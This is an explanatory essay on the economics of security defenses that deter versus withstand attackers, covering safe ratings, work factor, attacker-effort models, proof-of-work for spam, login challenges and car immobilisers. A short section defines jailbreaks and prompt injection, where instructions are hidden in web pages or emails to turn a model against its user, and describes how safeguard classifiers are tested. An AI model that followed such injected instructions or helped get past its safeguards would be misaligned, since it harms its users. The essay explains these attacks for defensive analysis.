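# Defenses that deter and defenses that withstand: what extra steps do to casual and determined attackers

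## What is the difference between deterring an attack and withstanding it?

Some security measures close off a route of attack. Many others leave the route open but make it slower, longer or more expensive to follow, so that the attacker loses interest, runs out of money or takes long enough for the police to catch him. A burglary-resistant safe, for example, slows the burglar down. The buyer pays for a number of minutes of delay, and nobody who builds or tests these safes claims that a burglar can never open one.

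The minutes come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American testing organisation whose standards arm, ULSE, lists the classes in its *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). TL-15, near the lower end, means fifteen minutes against tools, with the attack confined to the door and front face. *Burglary Rating Classification*, a page from the retailer Security Safe Store, describes this as "a limited degree of protection". TXTL-60X6 means sixty minutes against tools, torches and explosives, with attacks allowed on the body of the safe as well as the door. UL's *Personal Safe Sales on the Rise* (2008) mentions wrenches, power saws, crowbars and nitroglycerine among the testers' equipment. The testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches right through it. Another retailer, Safe and Vault Store, explains that the clock runs only while a tool is touching the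 safe, so a real burglar may need much longer than the rated time.

Home gun safes are rated on a less demanding scale. According to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, a safe at the lowest level must withstand one technician with common hand tools for five minutes. At the middle level, it must withstand two technicians with carbide drills and pressure devices for ten minutes. At the highest level, the technicians use the most advanced tools for ten minutes, and the safe must keep them from making a hole larger than two square inches. Every rating applies to one kind of attacker with set tools and a set time, and doesn't show whether the safe would resist a longer attack.

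A *deterrent defense* makes an attack more difficult, expensive or risky, but still possible. A *resistant defense* holds against an attacker who knows how it works and puts in as much money, effort and risk as the prize is worth to him. (The safe trade uses "resistant" more loosely, for anything that withstands a timed test.) Whether a safe is deterrent or resistant depends partly on its contents. A TL-15 safe holding two hundred dollars of petty cash is probably a resistant defense, because the drill bits and risk of arrest would outweigh what a burglar could carry away. The same safe would only delay a burglar who was after a tray of diamonds.

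### Work factor

The idea of measuring the effort an attack requires came to computer security from people who think about locks and vaults. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term *work factor* for the effort, in time, money or computation, needed to break a defense. The designer is supposed to compare the work factor with the likely attacker's resources.

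Saltzer and Schroeder use the example of a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. An attacker who types one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need almost 53 days of nonstop work to try them all, and about half that on average to find the right one. Saltzer and Schroeder allow that four letters might be adequate against this attacker. But an industrial spy or a foreign military with a large computer that tries a million passwords a second could try them all in under half a second. A work factor therefore means little unless the attacker's resources are specified.

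Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that work factor is one of the principles that apply "only imperfectly" to computers. The work needed to try every combination is easy to calculate, but many computer protections have no combination to try, and a systematic attack on them may be logically impossible. Attackers get past these protections indirectly, by waiting for a hardware fault or searching for a programming mistake, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. A designer may therefore know how long it would take to guess a password but not how long it would take to find a bug that bypasses it.

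### Secrecy as an extra step

The standard assumption when estimating what an attack would require is that the attacker knows how the system works. It goes back to the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who drew up requirements for military ciphers in 1883. *Kerckhoffs's principle* holds that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A key is small and its owner can change it in a minute, whereas a design sits in thousands of devices, and an attacker may obtain any of them. Saltzer and Schroeder adopted the same rule under the name "open design", and added that it is unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

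UL's safe testers see the drawings and engineering specifications and get around twenty minutes to plan before they start, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. An ordinary burglar has none of these advantages, so a safe's rating in minutes is a cautious estimate of how long it would withstand one.

*Security through obscurity* is the opposite policy, in which the defender relies on the attacker not knowing how the mechanism works. It deserves its bad reputation when it is the only defense, but there is a respectable argument for adding secrecy to other defenses, which Saltzer and Schroeder record in a footnote. People accustomed to military security mostly agree that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but some would still keep its design secret because secrecy makes breaking in harder and, especially, increases the risk of detection. Secrecy adds a step, since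 the attacker must first find out how the mechanism works. But once one person discovers the design and shares it, other attackers no longer have to take that step.

Something close to this happened with the Prologic electronic locks that Securam makes for safes. Two researchers, Omo and Rowley, found two ways to open them, and the more widespread one exploited a feature intended for locksmiths. Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, quotes Omo as saying that this method needs "no specialized hardware, nothing" and seems to work on almost any Prologic lock in the world. The abstract of their talk, in InfoconDB's *Cash, Drugs, and Guns*, promised a live demonstration on locks with a UL certificate for high security. The number of minutes a steel door is rated to resist attack doesn't help here because the intruder never drills the steel, which makes this a hardware example of the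 situation Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

The researchers told Securam in the spring of 2024. The company answered with legal threats, and they kept the method secret until they had found free legal help and could speak at the Defcon hacker conference in 2025. Even then they withheld enough detail to make copying difficult. Attackers still have to work out part of the method themselves, although anyone who looks now knows that it exists. Securam said that it would update its locks by the end of 2025 but had no plans to patch those already sold, so the owners of those locks depend on other people to keep the details secret.

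### Casual and determined adversaries

The computer scientist Fred B. Schneider (not the Schneier who wrote about the safe locks) advises designers to decide on the threat before they choose the defense. Otherwise, they risk building a system that defends against the wrong adversary (Schneider, 2007, *Schneider on Security*). Building on the work of a US Defense Science Board task force, he ranks threats roughly by their resources: funding, talent, time and organisational support.

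A *casual adversary* tries what is easy or already published and leaves when it fails. He may be curious, bored or looking for any easy target, and he has no particular interest in this one. He has little skill or money, spends an evening rather than a month, and has the same access as any member of the public. A *determined adversary* wants this target in particular. He studies the defense and keeps trying, and he may be able to learn or hire the skills he lacks. He also tends to improve his access as he goes, for instance by buying the same model of safe to practise on at home, or by opening a new account when a service closes his old one.

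Most real attackers fall somewhere between these descriptions and may have some of the traits without the others. Schneider notes that passion can substitute for money. USENIX's *Cost of Attack*, a lecture slide with notes, treats all of an attacker's resources as interchangeable, so that plenty of one reduces the need for the others. For example, patience can replace skill, and indifference to being caught can replace patience. The slide adds that the world has enough of these resources "to break any system". Its notes describe an outside auditor who attacked a client's network as a test. His work gave him knowledge, which he used to gain access, but he then set off the alarms and, in the slide's terms, ran out of time while still having the ability to continue.

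Schneider also distinguishes designing an attack from launching it, since either can take far more effort than the other. When most of the effort is in the design, a determined attacker can do that work once and a casual attacker can then repeat the attack with almost no effort, which makes the distinction between the two adversaries less clear.

### Good enough, perfect, and resistant to whom?

Engineers disagree about which attackers a defense should be able to stop. *SoK* (Fiebig, Lichtblau and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the security of common internet protocols and sorted them by the strength of the attacker the designers had in mind and the standard of protection they aimed for. "Perfect" security means using every possible measure to keep the attacker out, including measures against attacks that exist only in theory. "Good enough" security means a defense that stops most attacks and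 costs less than what it protects.

According to the review, aiming for perfect security may not be safer, because protocols designed to be safe against everything tend to be complex, and operators then misconfigure them or leave the security features switched off. But "good enough" security is ambiguous. Fiebig and colleagues trace it to the view that breaking a defense should cost more than the protected asset is worth, yet they also describe it as a wall that most attacks will not break. If nine in ten attackers are casual, a weak defense can stop most attacks even though the tenth attacker can break it for a tiny fraction of the asset's value. A deterrent defense can therefore meet the "most attacks" standard, but only a resistant one meets the cost standard.

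Ganesh, Banescu and Ochoa (2015), in *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems*, tried to say exactly when a defense that leaves a flaw in place still deserves to be called resistant. Their subject is software with known bugs, where the defense makes the bugs hard to exploit by randomising something the attacker needs to know. Take a flawed program *p*, a defense *d*, and a malicious program *p′* that an attacker *A* wants to run on the victim's machine. The defense is attack-resistant if, for every program and every malicious program within the stated classes,

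Pr[*A* gets *p′* to run inside *p* + *d*] ≤ ε(*n*),

where *n* is the length of the random secret and ε is a "negligible" function, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the secret grows longer. In one of their examples the defense scrambles a processor's instructions with a random 32-bit key. An attacker who slips in an instruction without knowing the key has at most one chance in 2²⁵, about 33.5 million, that it unscrambles into anything the processor recognises. Otherwise the program crashes and restarts with a new key.

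In the spirit of Kerckhoffs, the definition assumes that the attacker has the program's source code and knows its flaws. He can send *k* messages, read *k* replies, and base each message on the replies so far. Whether a defense counts as resistant can depend on *k*. For example, one common protection shuffles the places in memory where a program keeps its parts. Ganesh and colleagues judge it resistant for many programs against a technique that learns from repeated crashes, but only if *k* is small or the attacker cannot restart the program often enough.

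They also concede that it is practically impossible to show that a defense resists an attacker whose method is entirely unknown, because new techniques keep overturning old assumptions. That seems right, and it means "resistant" is always short for "resistant to a specified kind of attacker".

### Attacks on AI systems

The same questions arise for language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help it is meant to refuse. A *universal jailbreak* works across many such requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. *Prompt injection* targets the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against the user's wishes.

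Developers often add a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks what it judges harmful. This adds a step for the attacker, who must now get past both the refusal and the classifier. No one can calculate the work factor of either from its design, as one can for a four-letter password. Testers have to attack the system and record how much effort it takes to break.

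Much depends on the method of attack. *Query access* is the ability to send inputs to a system and see how it responds, which anyone with an account on a public chatbot has to some degree. A *static attack* is fixed in advance, and usually consists of running a published list of old jailbreaks against a new model. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker designs or adjusts inputs to defeat the target's particular defense, as the attacker in Ganesh and colleagues' definition does.

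Testers usually report the outcome as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack succeeds within a stated budget. Suppose a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 of the requests. The success rate is 4 percent by attempt and 30 percent by request. The 4 percent figure roughly describes a casual adversary who tries once and leaves, while 30 percent is a better estimate for someone who will try ten times. The experiment doesn't measure how often someone who tries a thousand times would succeed.

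A defense that only adds steps could reduce the number of attacks, because casual adversaries give up, and still not stop a determined adversary with query access, who can keep trying and learn from each failure. Both claims need testing against the evidence.

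## When does a harder target make an attacker work harder, and when does it make him give up?

An attacker who only wants money should attack when his chance of success times the prize is greater than the cost of the attack. For a prize of $1,000 and a cost of $1, any chance better than one in a thousand is enough. The cost includes his time, his computing bills and the risk of losing an account or going to prison. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) states this rule as a theorem, in which attackers go ahead only when the expected payoff of an attack, *pV* − *C*, is positive. Here *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the prize and *C* the cost. Because *p* depends on what both sides spend, an attacker can keep putting more into an attack without making the expected payoff positive, if his chance of success rises too slowly.

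According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), attacking stops being profitable once the share of attempts the defender blocks exceeds 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of an attack and *b* the benefit of a successful one. In the $1,000 example, that threshold is 99.9 percent. A defense that blocks 99 percent of attempts still leaves the attacker an average return of $10 on every dollar he spends.

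### How many tries are worth making

An attacker who can repeat the attempt also has to decide how much effort to put in. Suppose that every try has the same small chance of working, whatever happened on the tries before. The chance of at least one success in *y* tries is then 1 − e^(−*ay*), where *a* measures how weak the defense is. (When *a* is small, it is almost the same number as the chance of success on one try.) With a prize *G* and a cost *c* per try, the attacker's expected profit is

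*G*(1 − e^(−*ay*)) − *cy*.

Each further try helps only if all the others fail, so extra tries become less and less valuable. One more adds about *aG* · e^(−*ay*) to his expected winnings and costs him *c*. He does best to stop adding tries when the two are equal, which gives

y* = ln(*aG*/*c*) / *a* if *aG*/*c* is greater than 1, and y* = 0 otherwise.

His chance of success at that point is 1 − *c*/(*aG*). With *G* = $1,000 and *c* = $1, the results for four defenses of increasing strength are:

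| *a* | Chance of success per try | Best number of tries | Chance of at least one success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 46 | 99% | $944 |
| 0.00272 | 0.27% | 368 | 63% | $264 |
| 0.0015 | 0.15% | 270 | 33% | $63 |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | 0 | 0% | $0 |

Going from the weakest defense to the next one makes each try 35 times less likely to succeed, and the attacker responds by trying eight times as often. The chance of a break-in still falls from 99 to 63 percent, but by far less than the 35-fold improvement would suggest. A defender who counted only attempts might conclude that the new defense had made things worse. Further hardening makes the attacker cut back, and at *a* = 0.001 he doesn't start.

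Ebel and Mitra (2022) proved the general version of this result in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*. They adapted a model of weapons deployment from around 1951 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They write *s* for the chance of success on one try, so the chance of at least one success in *y* tries is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*y*, and the *a* used here equals −ln(1 − *s*). The prize could pay for at most *G*/*c* tries, or 1,000 in the example. The attacker never makes more than 1/e of that number, about 37 percent, however strong or weak the defense is. He reaches this peak, the 368 tries in the table, when *s* = 1 − e^(−e*c*/*G*), and he gives up when *s* falls to 1 − e^(−*c*/*G*).

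Ebel and Mitra call the spending that gets a defender to this second point the "Price of Deterrence". In their worked example, the prize and the defender's loss are both 10 units, each try costs the attacker 1 unit, and an undefended system has a 75 percent chance of falling to each try. If the defender spends *z* units, this chance becomes 75/(1 + *z*) percent. By their formulas, the attacker puts in about 1.9 units of effort against the undefended system. His effort peaks at 3.7 units when the defender has spent about 2.2, and drops to zero when the defender has spent about 6.9. (The caption to their chart gives 6.88 as the spending at the peak, but their formulas make it the spending that ends the attack.)

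The defender's total cost, meaning his spending plus his expected loss, is 9.3 units if he does nothing, 8.5 if he spends enough to bring the attacker's effort to its peak, and 6.9 if he spends enough to deter the attacker completely. Full deterrence is therefore cheapest here. Under an older model by the economists Gordon and Loeb, which assumes the attacker doesn't react, a defender with the same numbers would spend only about 1.7 units and expect a 27 percent chance of a break-in. But an attacker who can repeat his attempts would respond with almost his maximum effort and succeed 69 percent of the time.

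Full deterrence isn't always worth the cost. Ebel and Mitra find that the defender's best choice may be "all in", "some" or "none", depending on how weak the system is initially and how the defender's loss compares with the attacker's gain. A small change in the initial weakness can change the best choice and cause a large jump in spending. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) extends the approach to AI systems. In its model, the defender can also deter attacks by repairing flaws quickly, which reduces what an attacker can expect to gain from finding one.

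The model comes from weapons planning, and it assumes that the attacker pays for all his tries in advance, as a commander does when he fires a salvo of missiles. Someone attacking a computer can usually make one try at a time and stop when one works. If his chance of success is still the same after 300 failures, the next try is worth as much as the first was, so an attacker who was right to start has no reason to stop. At *a* = 0.0015 he would make 667 tries on average, instead of the 270 in the table, and would eventually get in. The point at which he refuses to start hardly changes, but his effort no longer tapers off before it. His effort keeps rising as the defense improves, up to about 1,000 tries, and then drops to zero. Real attackers often quit partway, probably because their money runs out or because repeated failure convinces them their chances were never as good as they had thought.

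### Preparation and cheaper tries

An attacker may also have to spend money before the first try, for example on finding a flaw or buying equipment. These costs can deter him even when each try would be worth making. At *a* = 0.0015 the attacker in the table expects a profit of $63, so he will stay away if preparation costs more than that. If it costs $300, he gives up when *a* falls to about 0.003. Without the preparation cost, he would make about 366 tries at that value of *a*, nearly his maximum.

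Preparation deters an attacker less when he can use it against many victims. The $300 comes to 30 cents each when spread over a thousand victims. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) measure the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack. They use this to explain why criminals seldom attack software with few users. An attack on a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but it doesn't cost a thousand times less. A defense shared by many targets therefore deters less than the same defense on a single target, because one investment lets the attacker reach all of them.

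Deterrence can also fail when each try becomes cheaper. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers who use AI agents can profit despite low success rates because they can make attempts on a massive scale, particularly as the models become cheaper to run. In the last row of the table, a try costs 10 cents instead of $1. The attacker, who had stayed away at the higher price, now makes about 2,300 tries, and the same defense fails 90 percent of the time.

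### A few attackers can do most of the harm

Success is worth more to some attackers than to others, so the same defense can make one give up and another try harder. Suppose there are 10,000 curious people who each do $10 of harm, 100 fraudsters who each do $1,000, and two determined attackers who each do $10 million. The curious people do $100,000 of harm as a group, as do the fraudsters, while the determined attackers do $20 million.

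An extra step that removes only the curious people stops 99 percent of the attackers but prevents only 0.5 percent of the harm. If it also removes the fraudsters, only two of the 10,102 attackers are left, but they cause 99 percent of the harm. Stopping one of these two determined attackers would prevent almost half the harm, though it would reduce the number of attackers by only a hundredth of one percent. A defender can therefore truthfully report that a new measure "stopped 99 percent of attackers" when it prevented almost no harm.

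The effort formula suggests that the attackers who do the most harm may also be the hardest to deter. Suppose that each try costs $1 and success is worth $1 million to a determined attacker. A defense with *a* = 0.001 is just strong enough to turn away someone after $1,000, but the determined attacker would try about 6,900 times and have a 99.9 percent chance of getting through. To make him give up, the defender would have to make each try a thousand times less likely to succeed or a thousand times more expensive.

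However, the harm an attacker does isn't always a good guide to how hard he will try. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* gives the example of a $1 million theft that damages the victim's reputation and leads to far greater losses in market value and future revenue. The attacker's effort depends on the $1 million, not on the victim's further losses. Some very harmful attacks may bring the attacker so little that a modest extra step would make him give up. In such cases, a defender who looked only at his own possible losses would overestimate the deterrent he needed.

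Counting attacks is more useful when each one does about the same small amount of harm. Spam e-mail comes close, since one message wastes a few seconds and the harm comes from receiving so many. A step that stopped 99 percent of spam would prevent most of the harm. But legitimate senders would have to take the step too, and the burden on them turned out to be the main obstacle.

### Charging computation for e-mail

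In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle before sending each e-mail. The puzzle would be slow to solve but quick to check. A few seconds of computing per message would hardly matter to someone who sends ten a day, but a spammer sending millions would need far more machines. This is called a *proof-of-work* scheme. It is purely a deterrent, because anyone willing to do the computation can still send the message.

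Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day, including purchase, electricity and connection. To make a profit of $100 a day from 100 machines, a spammer needed each machine to bring in $2 a day. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per e-mail, each machine had to send 40,000 messages a day, which a puzzle that took 2.2 seconds per message would prevent.

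But the going rate would probably rise if proof-of-work made spam harder to send. Laurie and Clayton thought it could return to the 0.1 cents per e-mail that spammers had once charged. About 0.003 percent of recipients bought something, so advertisers could afford that rate if they made at least $33.33 on each sale, and some were selling mortgage leads worth $50. At that rate, a machine could cover its costs and the spammer's wages with only 2,000 messages a day, so each puzzle would have to take 43.2 seconds. In the break-even rule, a higher cost of attacking could therefore also raise the prize.

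Laurie and Clayton thought it more realistic to assume that spammers would use other people's computers. Viruses had already infected perhaps a million machines, and a spammer who controlled them could solve the puzzles without paying for hardware or electricity. To keep spam down to 1 percent of legitimate e-mail, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, which would limit each hijacked machine to 250 messages a day.

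An average machine sent only about 60 legitimate e-mails a day, not counting mailing lists, so either limit seems to leave plenty of room. Laurie and Clayton cut the 2,000 limit to a quarter for legitimate senders, because spammers would buy fast machines and ordinary people would use whatever they had. Legitimate senders could then send about eight times the average under that limit, and about four times under the 250 limit. Laurie and Clayton also looked at one weekday's e-mail from some 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. The stricter limit would have stopped 1.56 percent of the customers from sending all their mail, and the looser one 0.62 percent. Measured by the hour, the stricter limit would have inconvenienced 13 percent of users and the looser one 5 percent, because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night while many people switch on their computer shortly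 before they write.

A single amount of computation per e-mail therefore had to stop a spammer with stolen machines and still let a small business send a few hundred e-mails in a morning, and no amount did both. Laurie and Clayton wrote that proof-of-work would need "many orders of magnitude" between what legitimate senders do and what attackers can do, but they had found a factor of four or eight.

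### Can the price depend on the sender?

Most of the replies accepted that requiring the same work from every sender would fail, and looked for ways to vary it. Adam Back, inventor of hashcash, the best-known proof-of-work scheme, suggested requiring work only for the first message to a new correspondent (Back (2004), in *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis*). He presumed, without hard figures, that much e-mail passes between people who already know each other, so they could accept more work for the occasional introduction. He admitted that online shops would remain a problem, since they have to write to many new customers. He did not expect spam to end, because advertisers still send a lot of junk mail on paper, where printing and postage cost far more than e-mail. He thought that spammers would probably choose their targets more carefully. Laurie (2004), replying under the same title, said that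 the analysis had only tested proof-of-work on its own, and that additions such as Back's might change the figures but would bring many complications.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed setting the price by reputation. They cited research by an anti-spam company which found that more than 95 percent of e-mail from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious. A new sender would therefore face a puzzle of about 346 seconds, and the price would fall to about 50 seconds after a run of clean messages. (The 50 seconds comes from Laurie and Clayton's May 2004 version, which contained an arithmetic error and put the daily limit at 1,750 messages.)

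Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, simulated a simpler system with two levels of proof-of-work, one high and one low. Any sender caught sending spam would have to do the higher level for a while. On average, each spam message took about 349 seconds of computation and each legitimate one 52 seconds. At those rates, a spammer's machine could send fewer than 250 messages a day and a legitimate sender's more than 1,600, which would solve the problem that Laurie and Clayton had found.

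The result depends on some generous assumptions, though. The simulated filter catches 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags only 1 percent of legitimate mail, figures Liu took from filter vendors' claims. Liu also assumes that someone will notice a hijacked machine within minutes. A filter that good could block the spam on its own, so the puzzle seems to add little protection. The same doubt applies to Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, which proposes using existing spam filters to decide which messages should require the extra computation.

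Liu agreed that requiring the same amount of work from everyone would not work. According to an article on CircleID, Dwork herself also agreed, saying that hijacked machines had made the idea unusable. *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reported that its author had still never seen a full refutation of Laurie and Clayton's analysis from five years earlier.

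The idea has since been reused against crawlers, the automated programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Anubis, a free program for website owners, makes a visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it can load the page. In August 2025, Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* how much computing a crawler would need to get past it. He counted 11,508 people who had marked the project as a favourite on the code-sharing site GitHub and supposed that each ran a protected website. A small cloud computer that Google provides free could solve enough puzzles in about six minutes to enter all of those sites for a week. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, estimated roughly that a program written for the purpose needs 1.3 milliseconds per puzzle, while a person using a browser waits between one and five seconds. On those figures, the puzzle delays people, whom it was supposed to spare,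 longer than it delays such a program.

Even so, the puzzle seems to keep many crawlers out. In a forum discussion, *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, someone from the publishing platforms Journal.fi and Edition.fi reported that traffic had fallen by 60–70 percent after they installed Anubis, with no reports of real visitors being blocked. (Ormandy did find many complaints from people with limited devices, and a reader who can't open a page may not write to its owner.) The computation required can hardly explain such a large fall. Most operators probably hadn't adapted their crawlers to solve the puzzle and found it easier to go elsewhere. In that case, the need to write extra code deters them, but an operator who has written it once can use it on every site that runs Anubis.

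### Attackers who don't fit the model

Ebel and Mitra assume that both sides are rational, care only about average profit and loss, and know the relevant numbers. This is a reasonable starting point for spammers and other professional criminals. Carlini and colleagues restrict their own analysis to attackers who want money, and list several kinds of attacker who don't. Curiosity drove early attacks such as the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet. In 1996 hackers with a political message changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice". Others attack to steal trade secrets, or to spy on another country or disable its infrastructure.

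A defender could apply the same formula to these attackers by assigning each a prize in dollars, but would have no good way to estimate that prize. Someone who breaks into systems for the intellectual challenge may value success more when the target is harder, so hardening it could make the attack more attractive. For a government agency under orders, the prize may have no useful dollar value. Carlini and colleagues say that states attempting sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they could need. If so, raising the cost of each try from $1 to $10 would have little effect on whether a state attacked, though it might slow the attack.

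Attackers can also misjudge their odds. In the discussion of spam, Back mentioned a theory that many of the people who paid for spam campaigns lost money, and that others were always ready to pay. If so, spam could continue long after it stopped being profitable for advertisers. Suppose an attacker faces the strongest defense in the table, with *a* = 0.001, but believes that *a* is 0.00272. He plans 368 tries, at a cost of $368. On average he loses $60, but his true chance of breaking in is still about 31 percent.

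The opposite mistake helps the defender. An attacker who believes a weak defense is strong won't test it, and Ebel and Mitra note that a defender might deliberately spread false estimates of the possible losses and gains. Such a bluff takes far fewer resources than a real defense, but it stops working on anyone who makes a few low-effort attempts and discovers the weakness.

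## Do extra steps stop casual attackers in practice?

When someone signs in to a Google account from a new device or an unfamiliar place, Google may ask for more than the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. An attacker who has stolen the password then has an extra step to complete. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined how fourteen of these *login challenges* performed against more than 350,000 real attempts to break into accounts. Three kinds of attacker faced the same challenges, so the results can be compared directly.

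### The same challenge against three kinds of attacker

Bots try leaked or guessed passwords on millions of accounts. Phishers send bulk messages that lead to a fake sign-in page and collect whatever people type there. Targeted attackers go after one particular person.

The researchers used Google's records from February to May 2018. They examined 300,000 sign-in attempts that Google's software had identified as coming from bots. Among 400,000 accounts whose passwords phishers had stolen, they found 50,867 challenges that Google had put to the phishers. Targeted attacks were much rarer, with 453 challenges on 214 accounts. The table gives the percentage of challenges that the attacker did not pass. Brackets show the margin of error where it is more than one percentage point, and a dash means fewer than ten cases.

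| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (± 9) |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (± 6) |
| Enter a code sent to a backup e-mail address | 100% | 92% (± 3) | – |
| Name the backup e-mail address | 73% (± 2) | 68% | 79% (± 26) |
| Name the phone number on file | 100% (± 16) | 26% | 50% (± 20) |
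| Name the place of the last sign-in | 100% (± 28) | 10% (± 2) | – |

A bot can't read a text message on the owner's phone, so it never gets past that step. It does better when Google asks for the backup e-mail address, probably because leaked databases often contain that as well. Phishers can trick the victim into entering a phone number or a location on a fake page as easily as a password, which is why those two questions stopped so few of them. They can also get the code that Google has just sent this way and enter it before it expires. The prompt works better than the code, perhaps because it shows the owner what kind of device is signing in and from where, and the owner can refuse.

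Phishers who tried to answer a security question were wrong 78 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for legitimate users. Some questions stopped phishers because the victims had forgotten the answers.

Targeted attackers are better at stealing text-message codes, and Doerfler and colleagues think this is because they have more sophisticated tools and more time for each victim. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, Google's summary of the work, describe criminal groups that charge around $750 to break into a single account. If the victim ignores the first message, the group may keep sending others for more than a month. At $750 per account, a group can put hours of work into each one, whereas someone running a bot against a million accounts can't give each even a minute of human effort. Thomas and Moscicki estimate that one user in a million faces this kind of attacker.

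The block rates for targeted attacks probably make the defense look stronger than it was. An attacker who skips a challenge to look for another counts as blocked, and 43 percent of the targeted attackers who met the phone prompt did this. Google limits the benefit of skipping by not offering a weaker challenge to someone who has failed a stronger one. The rates are also per challenge, and many attackers tried more than once. Successful targeted attacks involved between one and nine challenges, and unsuccessful ones between one and twelve before the attacker gave up. A text-message code that stops 76 percent of attempts therefore protects fewer than 76 percent of accounts if attackers can try again. Thomas and Moscicki report that adding a recovery phone number blocked up to 66 percent of the targeted attacks.

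The figures for bots have a different weakness, because some bots may only have been checking whether a password was valid and would have left without attempting the challenge. Doerfler and colleagues warn that the figures probably underestimate what bots can do. Their sample also includes only attackers Google identified, so it may leave out the most skilful.

The security key comes closer to a resistant defense than the other challenges. It is a small physical device that checks a website's address before responding, so a fake page gets nothing useful from it. Security keys blocked every attack in the sample, although only two of those attacks were targeted. Thomas and Moscicki add that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation.

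Extra steps also stop legitimate users. In an experiment that Thomas and Moscicki describe, 38 percent of users didn't have their phone with them when Google challenged them, and 34 percent couldn't remember their secondary e-mail address. Most users got into their accounts soon afterwards, but Google has good reason not to challenge everyone. It challenges only sign-ins that look suspicious, which avoids much of the difficulty that Laurie and Clayton found with requiring every e-mail sender to do the same amount of computation.

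### Counting the thefts that move elsewhere

Google's records show that many hijackers failed, but they don't show what the hijackers did next. Some may have given up for the day, while others may have tried a different account or another company's customers. Moving from a protected target to an easier one is called *displacement*. If every blocked attacker moves, a defense helps whoever installs it but leaves the total number of attacks unchanged.

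Car theft is a good case for measuring displacement because governments keep records of both protected and unprotected cars. An electronic engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits when the key isn't in the ignition, so a thief can't start the engine by joining wires together. A 1995 European Union rule made the device compulsory in all new passenger cars from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with one rose from about 20 percent in 1994 to 100 percent in 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used this sudden change to estimate how much theft the device prevented.

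Under the rule, whether a car had an immobiliser depended on when it was built. If owners had chosen, those most worried about theft would have been the most likely to buy one. They might also have parked more carefully or lived in areas with more crime, and a comparison of theft rates would have mixed these differences with the device's effect. Manufacturers also made the device standard at different times (1995 for the Volkswagen Golf and 1998 for the Ford Escort), so the economists could separate its effect from those of a car's age and national crime trends.

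They followed 24 models from 1995 to 2008 and calculated 3,597 theft rates, one for each model, age and calendar year, by dividing the number of cars stolen by the number on the road. A simple comparison of cars with and without the device would exaggerate the benefit, because thefts displaced from cars with the device raise the theft rate of cars without it. Suppose there are as many new cars as old ones, and thieves steal ten of each every year. If immobilisers in the new cars lead thieves to steal two more old cars and two fewer new ones, they steal eight new cars and twelve old ones. New cars are then a third less likely to be stolen than old ones, but the total number of thefts is still twenty.

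To allow for this, van Ours and Vollaard estimated an equation of the form

ln(theft rate) = β*I* + γ*D* + other terms,

where *I* is the share of cars in the group that have the device. *D* is 1 for cars without it in the years when newer cars of the same model had it, and 0 otherwise. The other terms account for the model, the car's age, the calendar year and the year of manufacture. The starting point for comparison is therefore an unprotected car before protected ones of the same model came on the market. β measures how much safer the protected cars became, and γ how much more often thieves took the unprotected cars that remained.

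Without *D* in the equation, β is −0.72, so cars with the device appear to have 51 percent fewer thefts (e^(−0.72) ≈ 0.49). With *D* included, β is −0.46 and γ is 0.26, which means 37 percent fewer thefts of protected cars and 30 percent more of unprotected ones. (The working paper treats −0.72 and −0.46 as falls of 72 and 46 percent, which is too high for changes of this size in a logarithm.) The version in the *Economic Journal*, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the reduction at 40 percent after allowing for displacement.

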